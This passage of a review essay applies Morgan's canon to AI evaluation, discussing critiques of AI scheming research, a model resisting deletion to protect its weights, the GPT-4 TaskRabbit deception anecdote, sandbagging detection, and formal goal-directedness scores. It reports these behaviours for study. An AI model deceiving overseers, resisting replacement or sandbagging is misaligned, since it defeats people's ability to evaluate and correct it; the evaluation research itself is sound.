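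This argument works only if the chimpanzees' alternative method is new. Associative learning is very old and occurs in nearly all vertebrates. If it is enough to solve the puzzle, chimpanzees didn't have to evolve anything new, and both accounts require only one change, the evolution of causal reasoning. Sober's argument still shows that we can't apply "choose the simpler explanation" until we say what to count, and evolutionary changes aren't the only option. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, points out that an associative explanation may need more assumptions about the animal's past experience.

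### Whether the lower explanation should win ties

The canon also has stronger and weaker versions. Early twentieth-century behaviorists took it to ban any explanation of animal behavior by mental states. Fitzpatrick dismisses this ban because whether other species have such states is an empirical question. Today, researchers more often write that we should accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, has argued that simpler processes can explain the experiments that seem to show animals monitoring their own thinking, and he concluded, at least provisionally, that the animals don't monitor it. Under a weaker version, researchers need only withhold belief in the more sophisticated explanation until they have dealt with the simpler one.

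Fitzpatrick asks why anyone should accept the lower explanation, rather than remain undecided, when the data also fit a higher one. If people tend to overrate animals, staying neutral is enough to correct the error, and a bias in the other direction adds a new one. The bias can also stop research too early. Karl von Frisch suspected that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is, but he took decades to establish this. Meanwhile, he could have settled for the simpler explanation that bees follow the scent on returning foragers.

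Even the weaker version of the canon restricts only higher explanations, though lower ones can also be accepted too readily. Fitzpatrick thinks many twentieth-century psychologists lacked enough evidence for their belief that conditioning explained all animal behavior. He would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which we endorse an explanation only if the evidence gives us reason to prefer it to the alternatives, whether higher or lower. Evidence here includes background knowledge. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thinking, and Fitzpatrick would count that against the hypothesis that it does.

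One defense of the canon is that lower processes are more likely to begin with. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that we already know habituation and classical conditioning are widespread, while sophisticated processes are probably rare. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody knows how rare they are, and that their rarity matters less for chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans, who have them. He also cites Randy Gallistel, who argues that traditional associative models can't even explain the standard conditioning experiments. If Gallistel is right, researchers have been defaulting to a process they never examined very carefully.

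Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, offers a different defense of the canon, that it forces researchers to investigate further and design better experiments. Fitzpatrick replies that skeptics need the same pressure. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* offers what may be a better reply to Fitzpatrick's call for neutrality, which is that a field benefits most when researchers with opposite biases compete, so each can follow a hunch and rely on colleagues to correct it. This fits the case of von Frisch, who didn't need to be neutral. It helps less when an evaluator has to give one verdict on one system, unless someone funds a second team to argue the other side.

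Morgan's own argument may be stronger than most of these. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace it to two assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. On these assumptions, if a dog can reason about latches, it can also learn by trial and error, and reasoning must have let its ancestors do something useful that trial and error couldn't. If trial and error explains everything that dogs do, there is no sign of that advantage, which is a reason to doubt that dogs evolved reasoning. The argument is about all of an animal's behavior, so it gives much less support to the lower explanation of a single trick. Clatterbuck and Sober mainly want to show where the argument fits in Morgan's thought, not to defend the canon.

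### Underrating animals and overrating humans

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that may have them. He considers it as much a mistake as anthropomorphism, and like Sober he argues from evolution that when closely related species behave alike, similar causes are a reasonable first guess. But this guess gets weaker as the relationship gets more distant, so it has some force for chimpanzees and very little for bees. Similar behavior can also have different causes even in close relatives, so the argument is more useful for choosing an initial hypothesis than for reaching a conclusion.

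In a 2013 paper on the canon, Cameron Buckner criticizes researchers for measuring animals against an inflated picture of human thinking, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation." People rely on cues such as eye direction to tell what others see, yet a skeptic may cite a chimpanzee's reliance on the same cues as evidence that it doesn't really understand what others see. As a remedy, Buckner adopts the philosopher David Hume's principle that an explanation of something humans and animals both do should apply to both. A defender of the canon can accept this and still ask for evidence of the higher process, as long as the same test would also detect that process in people thinking as they ordinarily do.

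In her 2012 paper *Simple minds*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends associative learning but not the canon. She thinks some researchers are blind to associative explanations, even though associative learning occurs in a great many species and shapes much complex human behavior. She thinks others are "simple-minded" and favor the associative explanation automatically, which neither Morgan nor his successors managed to justify. She advises researchers to spell out both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results, and then run the experiment. This takes more work than applying a rule. When nobody can think of a test that separates the two explanations, a researcher can follow Fitzpatrick and leave the question open.

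Curry doubts that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Morgan placed faculties on one ladder with humans at the top, so anything that wasn't very human-like had to rank low. The habit has lasted. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, observes that psychologists who call a process "more sophisticated" typically mean that it is evident in adult humans. An animal could have abilities that are complex without resembling ours, and Morgan's ladder has no place for them.

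Curry nevertheless wants to keep the canon. He compares it to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon, because it makes people think twice before they advance a hypothesis, even though it can't destroy one. It's unclear how much of the canon is left after this. Without a ladder, "lower" has to mean something like "less mentalistic", and Curry accepts that every observable behavior has some behaviorist interpretation, however contrived. Much then depends on Morgan's requirement that the lower interpretation be a fair one, and people will disagree about what is fair.

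### What comparative psychologists do with it

Surveys suggest that philosophers have partly been criticizing a position that few working scientists hold. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists for a 2025 paper. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the respondents didn't appear to interpret the canon as dividing associative from cognitive processes, as much of the literature does. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial on the survey, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past.

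An earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021), also found support for the canon. Of the 1,001 researchers invited, 210 completed it, and more than 70 percent of those 210 endorsed the canon as useful, many with caveats. About 39 percent said they often hope for one result over another in a study, and about 40 percent said they sometimes do. Yet 84 percent said they can often or always detach from their biases and run a fair test. Respondents were more worried about bias in the field than in their own work. Both surveys record only what researchers say, and Fitzpatrick suspects that many who state the canon in a strong form follow a weaker one in practice.

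### Applying the canon to AI

An evaluator applying the canon to a language model can't rely on evolutionary relationships. Biologists can call associative learning basic partly because it is widespread among animals, including honeybees and cuttlefish. A language model has ancestors only in the sense that its developers may have built it from an earlier model. De Waal's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a model and a person who write the same sentence do so by similar means. Morgan's assumption that higher faculties come with lower ones doesn't apply either, because a network can learn to write about strategy without having had to find food or avoid a predator.

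It is also unclear what "lower" would mean inside a network. We would probably say a child who remembers the answer to a sum is using a lower ability than one who works it out. But a table of answers for every pair of five-digit numbers would have about eight billion entries, while the usual method of adding them can be written in a few lines. If we measure simplicity by the length of a description, working out the answer is simpler than remembering it. The same could be true of goals. One general routine for finding actions that lead to an outcome may take up less of a network than thousands of separate habits, so training might favor the routine, even though Morgan would have called it higher.

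The biggest difference between language models and animals such as Morgan's dog is that the models learn from human writing. Their training text includes a great deal about people who lie, plot and seek power, along with fiction about machines that do so. When a model writes that it must hide its plans, it may be imitating this text, a rival explanation that has no close equivalent in animal studies.

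Imitation isn't obviously the lower explanation, because continuing a story about a clever schemer convincingly may require working out what the schemer would do next. It isn't necessarily harmless either, since a model playing a saboteur can do damage if it has access to a real server. But if a model is imitating rather than pursuing a stable goal, its behavior should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story. An evaluator can test this by presenting the same choice in a setting that is less like a story.

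### The apes who seemed to talk

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming" has repeated mistakes from an earlier search for minds like ours, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee from the American space program, named her Washoe and raised her in a trailer, with clothes and toys. She learned 132 signs of American Sign Language in her first few years with them. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla named Koko learned over 1,000 signs and invented names for things. The psychologist Herbert Terrace started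 his own project with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, and at first hoped to take Nim to Africa one day as an interpreter.

Unlike the others, Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers and analyzed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, much as Clever Hans's questioners had cued the horse. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it was made up of just "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", repeated with no apparent grammar. The data therefore fitted a more mundane explanation, that Nim had learned he would eventually get the orange if he kept signing. Washoe's "water bird" has a similar problem. She may have named the water and then the bird, and without a record of all her other combinations, nobody could say how often a pair of signs would make sense by chance.

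After Terrace published these results in 1979, funders withdrew from the field. They may have overreacted, which would be the error de Waal and Fitzpatrick worry about. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported on Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up symbols without formal drilling. They gave him several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. This suggests that apes understand more than Nim's signing revealed, though it doesn't show that Kanzi could speak in sentences.

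### Four criticisms of research on scheming

In the scheming studies that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers typically give a model a goal and then reveal information that creates a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model. In some runs the model deceives people or interferes with oversight. Summerfield and colleagues' first criticism is that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues don't object to such stories, but they want researchers to say how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances.

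They also find that many studies have no hypothesis and no control condition. Showing that a model sometimes misbehaves isn't enough, because random variation and mistakes would produce some misbehavior anyway. One study of cheating at chess counted certain unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but they might just have been bad moves. In another, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did, which is what we would expect if models simply follow instructions. A good control changes one thing at a time, and Summerfield and colleagues praise an experiment in which the only difference was whether the model had reason to think that its answers would affect its training.

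The third criticism is that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as scheming. Some include harm that a model does when told to, while others include only harm that nobody prompted. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the cover story often makes the results look worse than they are. Suppose a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and it sometimes does one and sometimes the other. They compare this to a model that has to recommend one dessert but has read that another is better. Nobody would call it an existential risk if that model's answers were equally inconsistent. They recommend varying how direct and how contradictory the instructions are, and measuring how the behavior changes across models and scenarios.

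Finally, they object to mentalistic language that goes beyond the findings. For example, some researchers concluded that models often know when they are being tested, because the models did better than chance at identifying which conversation transcripts came from tests. But a model that can recognize a test in someone else's transcript may not recognize one it is taking. Similarly, researchers should say that a system "deceives" only after they have established that it represents the truth accurately while saying something else.

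Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being inclined to hurt anyone. The comparison is helpful but limited, because an actor goes home after the play, whereas a model working as an agent always has some text that sets its role. It isn't clear which of its roles would correspond to the actor offstage. If the model acts like a gangster whenever a work assignment looks a little like a crime story, its users need to know that.

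They accept that the analogy with apes is imperfect, because AI capabilities grow quickly and those of chimpanzees didn't, and that researchers may therefore sometimes have to publish early. Another difference makes their demands easier to meet. The Gardners could raise Washoe only once, but an AI researcher can run the same scenario a thousand times and change one sentence, so there is little excuse for leaving out a control that takes an afternoon.

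They are less convincing about harm that comes from following instructions. They argue that a model that can scheme but has no inclination to poses a lesser kind of risk, because if it is fully compliant "you can tell them what to do". This is true for the person giving the instructions, but it is less reassuring if that person is a criminal, or if several people have given the model contradictory instructions and it has to choose.

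Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that scheming would be so dangerous that we should accept weak evidence of it. They answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how we judge the evidence. Both sides can be right here, because believing something and taking precautions against it are separate decisions. If $p$ is the probability that a model is scheming, $L$ the harm that a precaution would then prevent, and $c$ the cost of the precaution, it is worth taking when

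$$pL > c$$

A company can restrict a model's access to its servers because $p$ is 5 percent and $L$ is enormous. It doesn't have to claim that the model is scheming, and it shouldn't overstate $p$ to make its case sound stronger.

### Whether behavior counts as evidence at all

Some critics of AI testing go further than Summerfield and colleagues. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) finds that their arguments share a rule, which he calls the overattribution heuristic. It holds that success on a behavioral test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system has or lacks it. For Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that reason concerns grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. For the psychologist Gary Marcus, it concerns a kind of structured symbolic representation that he thinks neural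 networks lack.

Rushing translates the rule into probabilities. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a system understands language, $E$ its success on a test, and $A$ the presence of grounding. The heuristic then amounts to four conditions:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)$$

$$P(H \mid E, A) > P(H \mid A)$$

$$P(H \mid \neg E, \neg A) < P(H \mid \neg A)$$

$$P(H \mid E, A) > P(H \mid E)$$

By the first condition, success alone shouldn't change our minds. By the second, it should raise our confidence if we know that the system has grounding, and by the third, failure should lower it if we know that grounding is absent. The fourth says that, given success, learning that the system has grounding should make us more confident that it understands. Each seems reasonable by itself, but Rushing proves that together they imply

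$$P(A \mid \neg E) > P(A \mid E)$$

By this reasoning, a system that fails the test is more likely to have grounding than one that passes. A trash can would become a better candidate for grounding by not answering our questions, which is absurd.

An example with invented numbers shows where this comes from. Suppose that among systems with grounding, 80 percent of those that pass the test understand language and 60 percent of those that fail do. Among systems without grounding, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Passing is a good sign in both groups, so it can make no difference overall only if systems with grounding pass less often. If 25 percent of the systems that pass have grounding and 50 percent of those that fail do, then 35 percent understand language both among those that pass and among those that fail.

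The obvious repair is to say that success is very weak evidence instead of none. If success raises the probability of $H$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, then

$$P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E) = \frac{\epsilon}{P(\neg E)}$$

Rushing sees a dilemma here. If the fraction on the right is close to zero, passing and failing have nearly the same bearing on $H$, and in most cases the absurd result returns. If it isn't, $P(\neg E)$ must be very small, so we have to believe that almost everything passes. Rushing thinks this makes sophisticated behavior implausibly common.

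That second option is less of a problem for language models than it would be for rocks or trash cans. Practically every current model can write a poem or answer questions politely, so we are right to expect success before running the test, and we learn little from it, though we would learn a lot from failure. A skeptic can escape the dilemma by saying only this about easy tests, but not by dismissing hard and surprising results in the same way.

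Rushing's alternative is to consider the different ways in which a behavior could have come about, decide how likely each is, and revise those judgments as results come in. If a model does something that a theory of cognition says it can't, we should also become less confident in the theory. For the model that blocked the renamed "sudo" command, we can compare the hypothesis $G$ that it has a goal of protecting its weights with the hypothesis $I$ that it is imitating stories. If these are the only two candidates, Bayes's rule gives

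$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid I)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(I)}$$

Suppose we start 90 percent confident in imitation. In a dramatic scenario about an AI facing deletion, we might expect resistance with probability 0.9 from a model with the goal and 0.8 from an imitator. Seeing the model resist raises the probability of the goal only from 10 to about 11 percent. Now suppose the same threat appears as one line in a long configuration file, where we would expect resistance with probability 0.6 from a model with the goal and 0.1 from an imitator. If the model resists there, the probability of the goal rises from 10 to 40 percent.

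## Scoring goal pursuit from behavior

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for the threat in the configuration file were guesses. To replace them with figures other people can check, we need an explicit model of how a system with the goal would behave, and something to compare it with. Three scores published since 2018, all behavioral criteria, attempt this. They differ mainly in the comparison, which may be a mechanical rule, pure chance, or the best the system could have done.

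### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into two kinds of description. To describe a system as a "device", we give a rule that maps its inputs so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. To describe it as an "agent", we give a utility function and work out which actions would maximize that function. We can apply both descriptions to any system and see which makes the observed behavior more probable.

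Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration. Let $M_d$ be their probability if it is a device, averaged over all the device rules. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The averaging works much like Ockham's razor. A kind of description that could fit almost any behavior must spread its probability over all of them, which leaves little for the behavior that occurred.

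Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what lies directly ahead: a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules for choosing the next move. The device may sometimes depart from its rule. Treated as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. It may also make mistakes, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates.

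They made the triangle follow several paths and computed both probabilities, which imply these odds:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Along the walls, turning when one is ahead | Device | more than 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
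| At random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the wall-following triangle's path very well. An onlooker might still say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that wasn't among the four candidate goals. The odds also only rank the two descriptions against each other, and both may be poor. On the random path, giving each move a probability of one quarter would have beaten the device description by about 20 to 1.

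The result can depend heavily on whether we allow an agent to change its goal. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device description is favored by about a trillion to 1 if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description is favored by about 700 trillion to 1 if an agent may occasionally change its goal.

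### The same walk with a sense of smell

The odds depend just as much on what we think the system can sense, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, each of which is the only best move toward the red balloon. Under the agent description, the red balloon has a prior probability of 1/4. If every error rate $\epsilon$ is equally likely in advance, the probability of ten best moves in a row is

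$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{10}\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{11}$$

So $M_g = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{44}$, if we ignore the other three goals, which could only raise it.

Now suppose the ten steps take the device through ten different situations. Since we haven't seen what it does in any of them, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4 every time, and

$$M_d = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

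The odds for "agent" are then about 24,000 to 1.

But perhaps the balloon has a scent, and the device's situation is simply the direction that the scent comes from. For five steps it comes from the right and the triangle moves right. For the other five it comes from above and the triangle moves up. The first move to the right still has a probability of 1/4, but each repetition makes the next one more predictable. The probability of all five is

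$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{4}{7} \times \frac{5}{8} = \frac{1}{56}$$

The same is true of the five upward moves, so $M_d = (1/56)^2 = 1/3136$, and the odds for "agent" fall to about 71 to 1.

The triangle took the same steps in both cases. Someone who began 99 percent sure it was a device would end up 99.6 percent sure it was an agent in the first case, but would still think a device slightly more likely in the second. So if we underestimate what a system can sense, we will tend to overestimate how strongly its behavior indicates a goal, as people did with Clever Hans.

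We could try to avoid choosing the device's senses by considering every rule a computer program can carry out. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version of this, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter programs count for more. Some of these programs contain a general planner and a goal, and behave exactly like an agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds no more than the length of the planner to the description, so the odds for "agent" can't rise above a fixed limit, however long we watch. The limit may be very high, since a planner can be a long program.

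Counting a program's running time as well as its length greatly weakens this limit, but it can bias the comparison toward agents. The agent description's planning isn't counted, so if we can rewrite any device as an agent with a suitable goal, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the utility function twice, which seems rather arbitrary.

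Simon McGregor, who also worked on *Agents and Devices*, has since become more skeptical. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some goal in some environment. They doubt that we can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. The grid calculation is still valid despite this objection if we treat its result only as a comparison of four stated goals with a stated set of rules.

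### Doing better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues use chance, rather than a device, as the baseline for comparison. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Since a clumsy system can still have a goal, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy measures that randomness, which gives the score its name.

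For a single choice, these policies give option $d$ in situation $s$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of choosing $d$. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ rises the better option becomes more and more likely. When the system makes a series of choices, the expected utility also has to take the later ones into account. The score of a policy $\pi$ for the utility function $U$ is

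$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t} \right) \right]$$

where $n_t$ is the number of options at step $t$ and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid observes cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the score is

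$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 + \log 2 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options, while one that moved at random would score zero.

A value of 0.19 per choice means that one trial typically multiplies the odds for "it wants cheese" over "it moves at random" by about 1.2. Fifty independent trials would typically multiply them by about 15,000.

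MacDermott and colleagues also prove that doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. This is important because utilities have no natural unit. If they had plugged the utilities directly into the older method they adapted, counting the same cheese as worth twice as much would have made the mouse seem more goal-directed.

A drawback of comparing with chance is that any reliable mechanism scores high. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly gets the highest possible score for keeping the room near 20 degrees. The comparison with devices, however, would not strongly favor either "agent" or "device". A high score is therefore good evidence against accident but not against a simple mechanism, and anyone who takes Morgan's canon seriously should make both comparisons.

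### When we don't know which goal to test

An evaluator may suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose the variables that the goal might concern, here the users' preferences, and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. The variables shouldn't include the system's own outputs, because any fixed rule is optimal for a utility function that rewards the outputs it produces. A language model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would get the maximum score for the goal of giving that answer.

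The researchers tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 when measured against the reward they had set. When they widened the goal to three squares, the best policy's score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well by accident when the goal is easier.

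The search for the best-fitting utility function gave scores between 32 and 36 however wide the goal was. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the real reward did. The search therefore returned the narrower goal even though the wider one was correct, which is the "this cheese or any cheese" problem again.

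Careless mistakes also had a surprisingly large effect on the score. A policy that moved at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the real reward, but 26.1 when the search could pick the utility function. This is probably because the predictions are based on serious mistakes being rarer than minor ones, whereas a random move is no less likely beside a cliff. An agent that is strongly directed toward a goal but slips at random may therefore get a low score for that goal.

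Another of their theorems concerns goals that are only means to an end. Suppose this month's recommendations affect next month's clicks only through users' preferences at the end of this month. Then the recommender's choices this month score at least as high for some goal about preferences as they do for next month's clicks. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait a month for the evidence, but the score can't distinguish a recommender whose final goal is to change users' preferences from one that changes them to get clicks.

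All of this requires running other policies in the same environment and observing the results. For a real recommender, that would probably mean building a good simulator of its users. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may also be intractable for large problems, and their tests were small enough to run on a laptop.

### A mouse that follows yellow

What we think the system can sense affects this score too. We can put numbers on Rajcic and Søgaard's example of the mouse that is aware only of something yellow. Suppose a yellow block marks the side with the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the mouse goes to the yellow side 95 percent of the time. Its score for yellow is

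$$0.95 \log 0.95 + 0.05 \log 0.05 + \log 2 \approx 0.49$$

It gets the cheese if it follows the block when the block is right, or ignores it when the block is wrong. That happens with probability $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$, so its score for cheese is

$$0.77 \log 0.77 + 0.23 \log 0.23 + \log 2 \approx 0.15$$

The mouse's score of 0.15 for cheese assumes that it can tell where the cheese is, perhaps by smell, as well as detect color. On that assumption, the mouse seems to be after yellow, because a cheese-seeker would ignore the block when it was on the wrong side, and this mouse follows it. If the mouse can detect only color, following yellow is the best way to find cheese, so a cheese-seeker would do what this mouse does. Its score for cheese then rises to 0.49, the same as for yellow.

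In that case, watching the mouse for longer under the same conditions won't help. More training levels wouldn't help with the agent that ran past the coin either, since both candidate goals get the same score on those levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations in which we observed the system. Even two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the situation might reveal which goals are real.

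### Trying and being able

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 80 percent of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal, so its evaluation began with standard capability tests.

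An agent can pursue a goal much more often than it achieves it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents operating a computer for a user tended to pursue a task even when it was unsafe or couldn't be done. They showed this tendency in 80.8 percent of tasks on average. Two small models showed it in 84.4 and 88.8 percent of tasks but carried out the unwanted actions in only 21.1 and 17.7 percent. Someone who looked only at outcomes would have thought these two models fairly safe, when mostly they weren't capable enough to complete the actions.

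Many evaluations still measure only outcomes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the metrics researchers use for agents. Under goal-directed behavior, it lists rubrics and performance measures, such as the percentage of tasks an agent completes, but none of the three formal scores. A completion rate doesn't show whether an agent that completed 60 percent of its tasks did its best or could have completed 90 percent.

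Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a goal stated in its prompt. If $R_\pi$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains all policies with the same relevant capabilities $c$ as the model, the score is

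$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Random towers average 15 centimeters, and the model's skill at measuring should let it reach 16.8, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) \approx 0.67$.

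The tests all use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In the simplest, the model builds the tallest two-block tower and can measure any block any number of times, though each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. In another, it receives the heights at the start and must decide how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In a harder version, the model must also build the towers, while the program replaces a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last test combines all of this with unknown heights.

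To measure a model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues test it on each part of a task separately. When the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts in which they add errors of that size to the true heights and pick the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these towers shows what the model could have achieved.

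Most of the eight models fell short of their own abilities, usually because they didn't measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, output text saying it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest.

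The longer conversations in the larger tasks don't fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led Gemini models through the same steps one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organize the steps themselves. Encouragement had only a modest effect, with Gemini 2.0 Flash building somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it". Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

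The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for some Gemini models, the order was also similar on two other tests of persistence. One counted how often a model measured a block before answering, and the other recorded how high it built after its tower collapsed. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They may be right, but all these tests involve stacking or measuring blocks, and the ranking might be different on other kinds of tasks, such as coding.

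These results are quite old. The researchers queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. No rerun on newer models appears to have been published, and a rerun might not reveal much. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, objects that the benchmark was already mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 percent and even GPT-4 above 70 percent. Testing whether today's models are more goal-directed would require harder tasks that still divide neatly into parts.

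The commentary also suggests using the score to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. This would work only if the model tried harder on the separate parts than on the whole task. If it measured carelessly in both, its predicted tower would shrink from 16.8 to 16.2 centimeters and its score would rise to a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. That seems reasonable for a model that puts less effort into long tasks, but not for one that is hiding what it can do.

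A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. An apparent lack of motivation could then be a strong preference for brevity. An evaluator could test this by making extra measurements easy, for example with a single command that takes twenty. If the towers become as good as expected from the model's abilities, brevity was probably the reason.

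### Goals out of reach and outcomes that happen anyway

Rajcic and Søgaard describe several cases in which pursuing a goal looks the same as not pursuing it. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally useless, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave no differently from one that wanders at random. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so it would behave the same even if it wanted cheese. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

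Rajcic and Søgaard worry that an unqualified behavioral definition would make every agent goal-directed toward anything beyond its influence. Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids this, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the example of a stone. They are less sure about the example of a black hole, because we could treat falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes with the same utility.

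The formula gives zero there too if we fix the utility function. If two options have the same expected utility, $\pi_\beta$ gives them the same probability for every value of $\beta$, so the goal predicts no better than chance. How we describe the outcomes matters only if we also search for the best-fitting utility function. A mouse that always went left would then get a high score for wanting to fall in from the left.

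Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that zero is the highest score any behavior could get in a grid without cheese, so a mouse that scores zero there is technically as goal-directed toward cheese as a mouse can be. This is true, but it is a problem only if we take zero to mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, so we have to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

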